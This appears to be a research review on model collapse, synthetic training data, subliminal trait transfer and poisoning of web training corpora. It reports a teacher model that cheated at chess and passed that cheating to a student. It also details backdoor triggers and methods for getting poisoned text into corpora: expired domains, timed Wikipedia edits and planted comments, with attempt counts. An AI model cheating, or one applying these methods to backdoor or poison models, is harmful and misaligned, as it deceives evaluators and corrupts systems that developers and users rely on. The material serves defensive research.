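The definitions in the last four rows are closer to what most people fear will happen to language models. A model can lose rare facts while its average error hardly changes, so a proof that average error stays limited gives little reassurance about those facts. Schaeffer and colleagues note that nobody had yet connected the choice between replacing and accumulating data to any definition not based on average error.

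Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on accumulating data, and its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted any increase in error as a failure, so they took this as evidence that keeping real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

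The definition of collapse also shifts within papers. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as the loss of rare content. In their repeated bell-curve example, however, the expected error grows without limit because the mean drifts from its true value, which is a separate problem from losing the tails. In their language-model experiment, the perplexity levelled off, but they still called the outcome collapse, partly because later models produced text the first would never have produced. In their review, Xie and Hu write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible. The first statement fits the strict definition, under which the loss may be tiny, and the second fits a model that is already useless. A reader who combines them would conclude that a little AI-written text permanently ruins a model, which neither regression supports.

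*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds another definition of collapse, based on the probability that a single chain of models ends up away from the truth. This measure is more useful than the average over many chains, because a developer trains only one chain and the average can be misleading, as it was for the variance of the bell curve.

Schaeffer and colleagues also forecast that error will not rise catastrophically or without limit if developers continue to add data, improve its quality and keep old text. They expect models to lose some rare content, though they cannot say how much, and they think the benefit of extra data may change. Schaeffer and Kazdan co-wrote the accumulation papers, so the forecast comes from one side of the debate. It is still more careful than the claim that "collapse is a myth", and it fits the evidence from both sides.

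### Updated models and models that learn from each other

Most of these experiments start each generation from random weights, but developers also continue training finished models. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues tested that case in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, using collapsebench, a software framework that automates the loop of generating text, selecting from it and training on it. When the share of synthetic text was high, accuracy dropped consistently over repeated rounds. Realistic filtering of the synthetic text reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

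The web also contains the output of many models, while the classic experiments follow only one. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other’s Outputs?*, studied a setup in which several companies each start with shared public data and some private data. Each company's model then writes an equal share of new public text, and each company retrains on a mix of its original data and the new text.

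They chose this set-up after comparing the published training sources of the Llama, GPT and Phi families. For example, the second general-purpose Phi model used the same code collections and synthetic textbooks as the first, plus filtered text from Common Crawl. Developers have published much less about their sources since 2023, so the evidence for this practice comes from older models.

In both the theory and the experiments with language models, the companies' models learned from each other's private data. Suppose one company has licensed an archive about canals and another has no data on the subject. The second company's model can still learn about canals from web pages that the first company's model wrote. So when a fact drops out of one model's text, another model's text may still supply it.

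The drawback is that the models become more alike. In the regression version, their estimates move towards a consensus, including on questions where they originally differed. If the consensus is wrong, comparing one company's model with another's is less likely to reveal the mistake. Vu and colleagues left out new human text after the first round to keep the mathematics manageable, so models trained on the real web should converge less strongly than their theory suggests.

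Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, found an exact condition for collapse when each model learns only from certain others. They define collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give. They draw the models as points, with an arrow from one model to any other that trains on its output. A stable source is a point that doesn't learn from any other, such as a supply of human text or a model that no longer changes.

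In one of their examples, model A trains only on its own output, so its error keeps growing. Model B trains on A's output and on a stable source, but it also collapses because some of A's growing error reaches it in every round. Model C trains on two stable sources, and model D trains only on C's output. D doesn't collapse, even though it never learns directly from a stable source. In general, a model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model that no stable source reaches.

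Wu and colleagues prove this for linear regression and, with large samples, for a wider class of statistical models. If the result carries over to language models, the share of human text in a corpus matters less than the source of the AI-written part. Any model trained partly on Common Crawl has a supply of human text, so its output resembles C's more than A's. A developer could still collect pages written by a model like A. Filters would probably catch that text once it became garbled, but might miss it earlier.

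### What real crawls show

Developers run an uncontrolled version of these experiments whenever they train on a new web snapshot. In 2024, Hugging Face compared the snapshots in its FineWeb dataset by training two models on each of the 96 released from 2013 to April 2024, which took more than 60,000 GPU hours. Each model had 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on 27 billion tokens, drawn at random from its snapshot after basic filtering and deduplication.

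Some snapshots produced far worse models than others, and the last few produced some of the best. Hugging Face wondered whether AI-written text was the reason, and its count of phrases that ChatGPT overuses rose steeply in the same period. It concluded that synthetic text didn't seem to do drastic harm and might even help, but warned that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

The comparison can't separate the effect of AI-written text from the effects of other changes. The snapshots already varied widely in quality before ChatGPT existed, so something other than chatbots must affect it. Hugging Face checked whether the most common web addresses had changed and whether test questions had leaked into the text, but found no conclusive explanation. The crawler may have visited better sites, or the newer pages may have matched the tests more closely. Either change could hide any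 harm from AI-written text.

The amount of AI-written text was also still small. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues estimate imply that about 7% of pages in April 2024 contained some, compared with 23.6% in August 2026. The models that wrote the 2024 pages had been trained mostly on human text, so training on them was closer to the first generation of a collapse experiment than to the tenth. The benchmarks mainly covered common sense and school subjects, so they would hardly show a loss of rare facts.

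No newer study appears to have repeated the comparison snapshot by snapshot. In a fairer test, researchers would take two samples from a single snapshot, remove the pages that a detector flags from one of them, and match the samples for subject, length and website. They would then train a model on each sample and test rare facts as well as average performance. Detectors miss some AI-written pages and wrongly flag some human ones, so the test would probably understate the difference, but it would hold the date and the crawler constant. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that FineWeb now includes crawls up to June 2025, so the material for such a test is available.

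## Why do developers train on synthetic text on purpose?

OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, specialised internal models and models from other companies to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says the specialised models add data in domains, languages, tasks and formats where suitable data is scarce. They may generate examples of following instructions, reasoning, coding and safe behaviour. OpenAI doesn't state how much of the training data is synthetic.

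Good web text is also running short compared with the size of training runs. Developers can repeat it, but the benefit shrinks after about four passes. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to have a model rewrite the text instead.

### Where the extra information comes from

A model that trains only on its own unselected output has nothing new to learn from it. Each method of deliberately producing synthetic data therefore needs another source of information.

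In rephrasing, that source is an existing page. A developer could give a model the canal museum's page and ask for a list of questions and answers about the lock, with every date taken from the page. Su and colleagues at NVIDIA kept 4.4 trillion tokens of web text from 99 Common Crawl snapshots and used a model with 12 billion parameters to produce another 1.9 trillion by rephrasing. The model rewrote low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia and turned high-quality ones into summaries, lists and question-and-answer pairs. The team stresses that it didn't use the model "as a knowledge bank".

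A developer can also have the generator write a whole new document, such as a textbook chapter, from only a topic or a few keywords. The facts then come from the generator's weights. The new model can still learn something if the generator trained on more or different text, but it also learns the generator's mistakes.

In distillation, a model called the student learns from a teacher, which is usually stronger. The student can train on the teacher's answers or on its probabilities for every possible next token. With probabilities, the loss at each position is

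−Σ q(v) log p(v),

where q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) is the student's. If the teacher gives "restored" 70% and "repaired" 25%, the student learns that both words fit, whereas a single written answer would show it only one. The extra information comes from the teacher's size and training, so it stops at what the teacher knows.

The remaining method is to generate many answers and keep those that pass a check, for example by running a program's tests. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of problems, and the check accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

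0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 83%.

When developers check a generator's answers and keep only the good ones, the next model trains on far better answers than the generator usually writes. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a strong outside model to verify answers to exercises. They also cite earlier work in which this kind of selection prevented collapse. Selection works best for mathematics and code, where a right answer is easy to recognise.

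### What rephrasing adds to plain web text

BeyondWeb is a rephrasing method from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has an interest in the result. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) used it to train a 1-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, and models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens each. These models scored on average 6.7, 7.3 and 7.1 percentage points higher, respectively, across 14 tests than models trained on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset. The largest model needed only 23.2 billion tokens to match its RedPajama counterpart trained on 180 billion. That saving doesn't account for the compute used to generate the synthetic text.

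Some of this gain came from choosing better pages, because BeyondWeb started from a high-quality selection. A smaller experiment with 1-billion-parameter models and 20 billion tokens gives a fairer comparison. Models trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens of good web text scored 45.5%. Replacing the second pass with a rephrased version of that text raised the score to 49.2%, and the full BeyondWeb method reached 50.4%. Using rephrased versions of poorer pages for the second half gave 48.6%, so the new information in those pages didn't make up for their lower quality.

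Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared rephrasing methods independently of DatologyAI. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, normally half rephrased text and half original web text, and averaged the scores from 12 tests. The best plain web dataset, DCLM, scored 13.77 out of 100. Models this small do badly on many of the tests. The table shows four new formats the team tried.

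| Format of the rephrased text | Half rephrased, half web | Rephrased only |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problem | 15.31 | 15.20 |
| Table with a question | 14.83 | 13.74 |
| Frequently asked questions | 14.45 | 13.12 |
| Step-by-step tutorial | 14.30 | 12.32 |

The instruction given to the generator mattered most. Of eight instructions from earlier work, only one, which asked for varied questions and answers, clearly beat DCLM. The generator's size mattered much less. With the mathematics format, a generator with 270 million parameters gave a score of 13.80, one with 1 billion gave 15.31 and one with 27 billion gave 14.76. Rephrasing therefore needs fairly little compute. The team produced FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 GPU hours, while an earlier project had used roughly 352,000 GPU hours for 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model.

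The scores may overstate how much the models improved overall. The table format raised the score on one reading test by 18.7 points but lowered the score on a test of everyday common sense. Niklaus and colleagues caution that a format can raise scores simply because it resembles the test.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, largely avoided this problem by measuring the loss on ordinary text, mostly from the Pile. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. With large token budgets, training on a mix of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than training on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on newly generated textbooks alone was notably worse.

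Kang and colleagues got their best results with about 30% rephrased text, whereas Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores at 60–80%. The different measures probably explain part of the gap, since Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text, and a model has to predict the way people normally write to get a low loss. Kang and colleagues also mixed the rephrased text with unfiltered web pages, while Niklaus and colleagues used a high-quality selection.

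Kang and colleagues also estimated the loss that each mix would approach with unlimited data and model size. The estimate was lower for every mix that included synthetic text than for web text alone. Dohmatob and colleagues found that a fixed share of synthetic data leaves an error that more data can't remove, but their theory assumes that the real data matches the test data. Unfiltered web pages are a poor match for the Pile's books and articles, which may explain the apparent conflict. Kang and colleagues' estimates also extend far beyond the models they trained, and cover only one generation of training on synthetic text.

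### Why AI-written web text is different

The gains from rephrasing are weak evidence that AI-written web text is harmless, because developers can check the synthetic text they make. They know which model wrote it and, if it is a rephrasing, which page it came from. They can compare a rephrasing with its source page, test the generator, and discard a batch if a small model trained on it does worse. AI-written web text comes without a label or a source page. An old, weak model may have written it, and perhaps nobody read it before publication.

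### Repetition, copied errors and uneven skills

Text that developers generate on purpose can still be too uniform. Niklaus and colleagues compared 1,000 mathematics problems from each of two generators, each with 1.7 billion parameters. Qwen 3 followed the required format every time, but 115 of its texts began with identical words. SmolLM2 never used the same opening more than three times, though only 68% of its texts contained a complete solution. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still did better, averaging 16.55 across the four formats against 14.49 for Qwen 3, so a developer who selected text only for following the format would have picked the worse generator.

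Errors are a bigger problem with small generators. In Yu and Xiong (2026), *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, a 1-billion-parameter model turned web pages into questions, comparisons and similar formats. Only 34.8% of its texts were faithful to the source, and 57.0% contained a wrong or unsupported answer. After the researchers trained the generator with a reward for faithfulness, 96.1% of its texts were rated faithful. That figure is probably too high, because the same software scored the texts and supplied the reward. In a separate check of how well names matched the source, the share of texts scoring above 80% rose only from 62% to 76%.

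The improved generator was still very useful. Yu and Xiong trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of human text plus rephrased versions, 70 billion tokens in total. It averaged 58.6% on nine tests, while a model trained on 70 billion tokens of fresh web text averaged 57.8%. A model trained on the same 4 billion tokens repeatedly averaged 54.5%. Some of the gain may have come from the generator's own knowledge, since its developer had trained it on far more than 4 billion tokens. The rephrased text was also still somewhat more predictable than the original, so it had lost some variety.

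A model can invent more when the documents it generates don't closely follow a source. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025) found factual errors in 15.1% of sampled synthetic documents from a smaller experiment and 8.7% of those from a larger one, and it reports fewer errors in real documents. Even perfect rephrasing repeats any false claim on the original page, so a developer who rephrases the page in four formats adds four more copies of that claim.

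Synthetic exercises can also make a model's strengths and weaknesses more extreme. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on accumulated synthetic data and estimated its mastery of different skills in school mathematics. It improved at problems about money and data, which it already handled well, and got worse at algebra and scheduling. The researchers think this happens because a model tends to write the kinds of exercises it can already solve. Checking the answers doesn't change which kinds it writes. When they directed the generator towards weak skills and selected exercises of suitable difficulty, a 4-billion-parameter model's average on four tests rose from 71.1% to 72.9%. Human-written exercises raised it to 71.9%.

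### Traits can pass through unrelated text

A model can also pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed any output that mentioned the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model, according to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Broadly harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student through numbers.

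Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. In a simplified version, the teacher's weights then change by a small amount, Δ. For any input, its outputs change by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference from those outputs, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap with the teacher's change is

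Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. Copying the teacher's numbers therefore can't move the student away from the teacher's overall change, and usually moves it closer. That change includes the love of owls. If the student starts with different weights, it has a different J and this guarantee no longer holds.

Filtering by meaning doesn't reliably prevent the effect. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal, had it paraphrase sentences, and used other models to remove paraphrases that changed the meaning. When the model told to love dolphins paraphrased unrelated sentences, a student model trained on the results chose dolphins 19 points more often than one trained on neutral paraphrases. The increase was 18 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. But the effect varied a lot by animal, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

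Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small added set. It also depended on using the same background instructions in training and testing. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the original instructions but in 13% without them, close to its starting rate of 9%. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. The effect is therefore not just a product of LoRA, though it may still be fragile.

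For GPT-6 Astra, transfer between different models matters more. OpenAI didn't build it by fine-tuning an earlier model, so it presumably started from different weights than the GPT-5 models that wrote some of its data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer through numbers between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang and colleagues did find some transfer between different models, but it was mostly much weaker than when teacher and student came from the same model. In the same-model case, 97% of students favoured the chosen animal more than any control student did, typically by 35 points. When the starting weights and the order of the training text both differed, 19% did, typically by less than one point.

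Training on the teacher's probabilities transferred preferences more consistently. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, even though the training text never mentioned bears. The probabilities can reveal the preference because the teacher rates words related to bears as more likely than it otherwise would. When the researchers left animal names out of the calculation, transfer fell sharply.

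More serious traits than a favourite animal can also pass from teacher to student, at least when the models have the same starting weights. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a simple backdoor by training it to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. In another test, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

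The students in these experiments trained on one teacher's output, so the effect could be much smaller in a corpus that mixes many sources. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also describes a method that identified and prevented the transfer of such traits without harming performance on the intended task. Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping a record of which model wrote each text and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Developers can do this for the synthetic text they commission, but not for pages written by unknown models.

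## Can an outsider get text into a training corpus?

An outsider can get text into a training corpus, but usually can't tell whether it worked. Anyone can publish a website and wait for crawlers to collect it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a group that investigates disinformation, found pages from a pro-Kremlin network of sites in Common Crawl. But a crawler may never visit a new site, and the curation pipeline deletes most of what crawlers collect.

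An attacker can also try to add text to pages that datasets already use as sources. The inclusion probability is the chance that such an attempt gets the text into a finished training corpus. Researchers have studied this for abandoned web addresses, Wikipedia edits, public comments and adverts.

### Web addresses that change hands

Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the content. This is common for image datasets, whose creators may lack the storage or the rights to distribute the images. Each entry pairs an image's address with a caption, and users download the images themselves, perhaps years later. By then a site's owner may have let its domain name expire, so somebody else can buy the name and put a different image at the old address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because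 the dataset's creators and its later users see different content.

The team looked up the prices of expired domains in ten image datasets. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M. When COYO-700M came out in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total. Its creators had spent nearly a year collecting the image addresses, and some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

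The researchers tested whether people still downloaded these datasets by buying six expired domains from each and logging the requests, which they answered only with error messages. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who used it to show adverts.

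Dataset creators can prevent the attack by publishing each image's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The user's software then discards any image that doesn't match its hash. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the owners, six of the ten datasets adopted hashes, although LAION-400M made them optional. The team also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. But three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

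One reason large datasets lack hash checks is that these checks also reject harmless changes, such as a resized picture. Of the 3.3 million images in an older dataset, Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only on datasets without standard integrity checks. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them.

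Split-view poisoning matters less for text because Common Crawl and FineWeb distribute the text itself. A later change to a page can't affect the copies that people download, so someone who bought the canal museum's expired domain could influence only later crawls.

### Edits made just before a snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl its live pages, but it offers complete copies twice a month. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but if Wikipedia's software copies the article first, the bad edit stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. Its effects could last for years, since developers keep using old copies, such as those in the Pile.

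The software copied articles in a predictable order, so the researchers could estimate when it would reach each one, usually to within about 30 minutes. An edit has to be made before the article is copied, but if it is made too early, editors might reverse it first. About 32% of reversed edits had stayed up for more than an hour. From these figures, the researchers estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed edits to the English Wikipedia would get into a copy. They used records of past edits and made none themselves.

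That 6.5% is the chance that one edit succeeds, not the share of the encyclopedia that one attacker could realistically change. Wikipedia would probably block anyone who vandalised thousands of articles. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back so that trusted editors could correct it. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report a change to the procedure.

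The effect of poisoning Wikipedia depends on its share of the training corpus. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports a share of 4.3% for the original OLMo models. At that share, an attacker who poisoned 6.5% of the Wikipedia text would control just under 0.3% of the corpus.

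Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). The same attack would then reach about 0.004% of the corpus's documents. Its effect could be larger, since developers often repeat Wikipedia text during training.

### Comments on other people's pages

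About 97% of Dolma 3's documents come from Common Crawl, so Graf and colleagues looked for a way to insert text through ordinary websites. Suppose the canal museum lets visitors comment below its page about the lock. A crawler downloads the comments with the rest of the page, and the filters evaluate the page as a whole. A visitor's false claim could enter a corpus because the museum's own writing is good.

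The researchers split the inclusion probability into three parts:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

For the first part, they checked 181,857 pages from a December 2025 snapshot and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced comments in the stored pages with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the Dolma 3 pipeline. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

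The filters removed far more. Rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Together they kept 5.5%. The inclusion probability is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

In Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To get 250 documents into the corpus at this rate, an attacker would have to try about

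250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

Most of these attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments. Roughly one in 25 of those would reach the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting, which spammers have used for years.

They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3. The comparison shows how much of the web is open to this kind of poisoning. A real attack would be much smaller, because an attacker would have to try to poison every page in the archive to reach that many documents.

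### Why the true figure could be higher or lower

The 3.4% covers every page where the researchers detected comments, including pages where a stranger can't post. In a larger count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%, and getting 250 documents into the corpus would take roughly 820,000 attempts. Attackers can create accounts on some of the other sites, so the true probability may lie between 0.03% and the estimate based on the full 3.4%.

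Moderators and spam filters would further reduce the number of comments that reach a training corpus. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own local copies of website software, because posting on real websites could have harmed the sites and their users. They therefore couldn't measure how many comments would stay up on real websites.

The estimate also assumes that a crawler visits the page while the comment is there. The stored pages came from a finished snapshot, but an attacker has to wait for a future one, and Common Crawl doesn't revisit every page. On the other hand, a comment that stays up for years could enter a dataset like FineWeb once per snapshot.

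The choice of pipeline could make an even bigger difference. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl pages on its own reconstructions of three other pipelines, including that of DCLM, the web dataset used as a baseline in rephrasing experiments. The last column of the table combines each survival rate with Graf and colleagues' figures for comments and extraction. It is a rough guide, because pages with comments may fare differently from other pages and each pipeline extracts text differently.

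| Pipeline | Pages that survive | Attempts needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 15.3% | about 67,000 |
| FineWeb | 8.7% | about 120,000 |
| Dolma 3 (pages with planted comments) | 5.5% | about 190,000 |
| DCLM | 0.2% | about 5 million |

Changing only the text extraction software can change which pages pass a corpus's filters. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran the same pages through three different extractors and then applied DCLM's filters. Of the pages that passed with at least one extractor, only 39% passed with more than one.

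Graf and colleagues extracted text with Resiliparse, which may keep unusually many comments. In *WCXB* (2026), a comparison of extraction software, Resiliparse let through more text from outside the main content than Trafilatura, which FineWeb's developers used (22.8% against 6.6%). Trafilatura's documentation lists comment sections as an optional setting, so a developer can leave them out.

Large AI companies don't publish their filters, and those that run their own crawlers don't disclose which pages they fetch or store, so outsiders don't know which of these choices they make. The probability that a comment enters their training data could be close to zero if they remove comment sections, or higher than 0.13% if they filter less strictly than the Dolma 3 pipeline does.

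### What filters and rephrasing remove

Filters remove planted comments mostly because of the page around them. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of pages survived filtering with their original comments and 5.5% with planted ones, a difference they don't consider significant. Many of the losses had nothing to do with quality, since the English-language filter removed about 60% of the pages that reached it.

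*Anti-AI in the Wild* found the same weakness with other kinds of poison. The researchers compared examples from three published poisoning attacks with their clean originals, and the survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. They also tested code that a data-poisoning service had filled with deliberate errors. Two thirds of a hand-checked sample contained mistakes, yet the code passed a public code pipeline 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for unfiltered code from GitHub.

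The same service's false or illogical text survived less often, with 13.0% passing the FineWeb pipeline. But most of the text the pipelines removed failed a rule requiring most words to contain a letter. Genuine technical documentation failed that rule even more often, so a stricter version would remove useful text along with the poison.

Rephrasing web pages before training also changes the wording of any planted text. Graf and colleagues tested whether the important part of that text survives. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite more than 250 poisoned pages for each kind of poison, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia.

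| Planted text | Part that had to survive | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
| A harmful answer to a question containing a trigger | The answer's content | 70.0% |
| The same | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | The trigger and the characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |

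The rephrasing model removed most of the text that looked unnatural, as one would expect when the instructions ask for good English. This is a serious obstacle to a backdoor, because the trigger has to appear in the training text. If triggers survive only 6.7% of the time, an attacker needs about 15 times as many attempts, or nearly 3 million for 250 documents. The obstacle disappears if the developer also trains on the original pages, which developers may do because rephrased text often works best when mixed with ordinary web text.

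A false claim in plain prose looks like any other sentence, and about two thirds of these claims survived rephrasing. At that rate, rephrasing a page in four formats would add an average of 2.6 copies of each false claim. A newer model told to check facts might remove more of them, but Graf and colleagues tested only one model and one set of instructions.

### Why adverts don't work

Adverts are unlikely to get an attacker's text into Common Crawl, although they look like an easier route than comments because an attacker can pay an advertising network to show the same text on thousands of sites. The network chooses an advert only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves the page without running them. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advert slots on 330,567 Common Crawl pages and found no text adverts. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders.

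Some other crawlers do run the scripts, so the researchers also loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser. Most slots then filled, but 76% of them contained adverts in separate frames, which aren't part of the page's own text. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself, but the researchers found only topic suggestions generated by Google and stray code there.

The result doesn't rule out every kind of paid text, because Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles and other adverts that a site's owner places directly. A crawler can read a sponsored article as easily as any other, but the attacker has to persuade each owner to publish it, which makes it hard to reach thousands of sites.

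### Small languages and open datasets

Carlini and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia analysis for 35 other languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable than English. The estimated success rate for a well-timed edit ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Corpora in these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia. Multilingual BERT, for example, was trained entirely on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

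Planted text can also make up a larger share of the training text in a smaller language. Suppose a corpus has 30 pages about a medicine in one language and 30,000 in English. Fifteen planted pages would make up a third of the pages on it in the smaller language, but only 0.05% in English. Graf and colleagues raise this concern but couldn't test it, because their pipeline kept only English pages. An English-only corpus would exclude most of this text, so the danger is mainly to multilingual models and the people who use them in smaller languages.

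Fully open datasets are also exposed because attackers can test text before planting it. The developers of Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb publish their sources and filtering tools, so anyone can check whether a text would pass. It isn't clear how much this helps an attacker. When Graf and colleagues repeatedly revised their planted comments in response to the filters' results, the comments' survival rate didn't increase significantly. That makes sense if most comments are lost because of the page they're on rather than their own text.

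Openness also lets outsiders look for planted text. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, for example, searched FineWeb for nonsense pages. Outsiders can't search GPT-6 Astra's training text, so they would have to look for signs of poisoning in the model's behaviour.

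## How much poisoned text does it take to change a model?

As few as 250 poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor in a model with up to 13 billion parameters. In the experiment that showed this, the number needed stayed the same while the rest of the corpus grew more than fortyfold. More complicated behaviours seem to need far more text, and post-training removes some of these behaviours almost completely.

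### The older assumption: a share of the corpus

Researchers used to describe an attack by its poison rate, the share of training tokens that come from poisoned documents. Zhang and colleagues mostly used a rate of 0.1%. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that is 10 billion tokens, or 20 million pages of 500 tokens each. If attackers need a fixed share, their task gets harder as training corpora grow.

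Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. They planted four behaviours, each in a separate set of models. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first on example answers and then on human preferences between answers, and tested whether the behaviours survived.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | After post-training, at a rate of 0.1% |
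|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Favouring a product or a false comparison | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

Without the trigger, the models poisoned to write gibberish wrote as well as clean ones. The third attack failed, but the trigger still changed those models' answers, often making them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues think their models may have been too weak to learn to answer harmful requests coherently. A stronger model might therefore retain this backdoor.

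The team also tried lower rates for the gibberish attack. It clearly persisted at 0.001%, which is a million tokens out of 100 billion, but not at 0.0001%. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment couldn't show whether an attacker needs 0.001% of the corpus or a million tokens regardless of the corpus's size. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 100 million tokens.

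### A fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues separated the two possibilities by enlarging the corpus while keeping the amount of poison fixed. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 randomly placed poisoned documents. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

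The poisoned documents again trained models to write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers had each model continue unseen passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

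The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table gives that amount as a share of five of the corpora.

| Model | Training tokens | Share from the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual text | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
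| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

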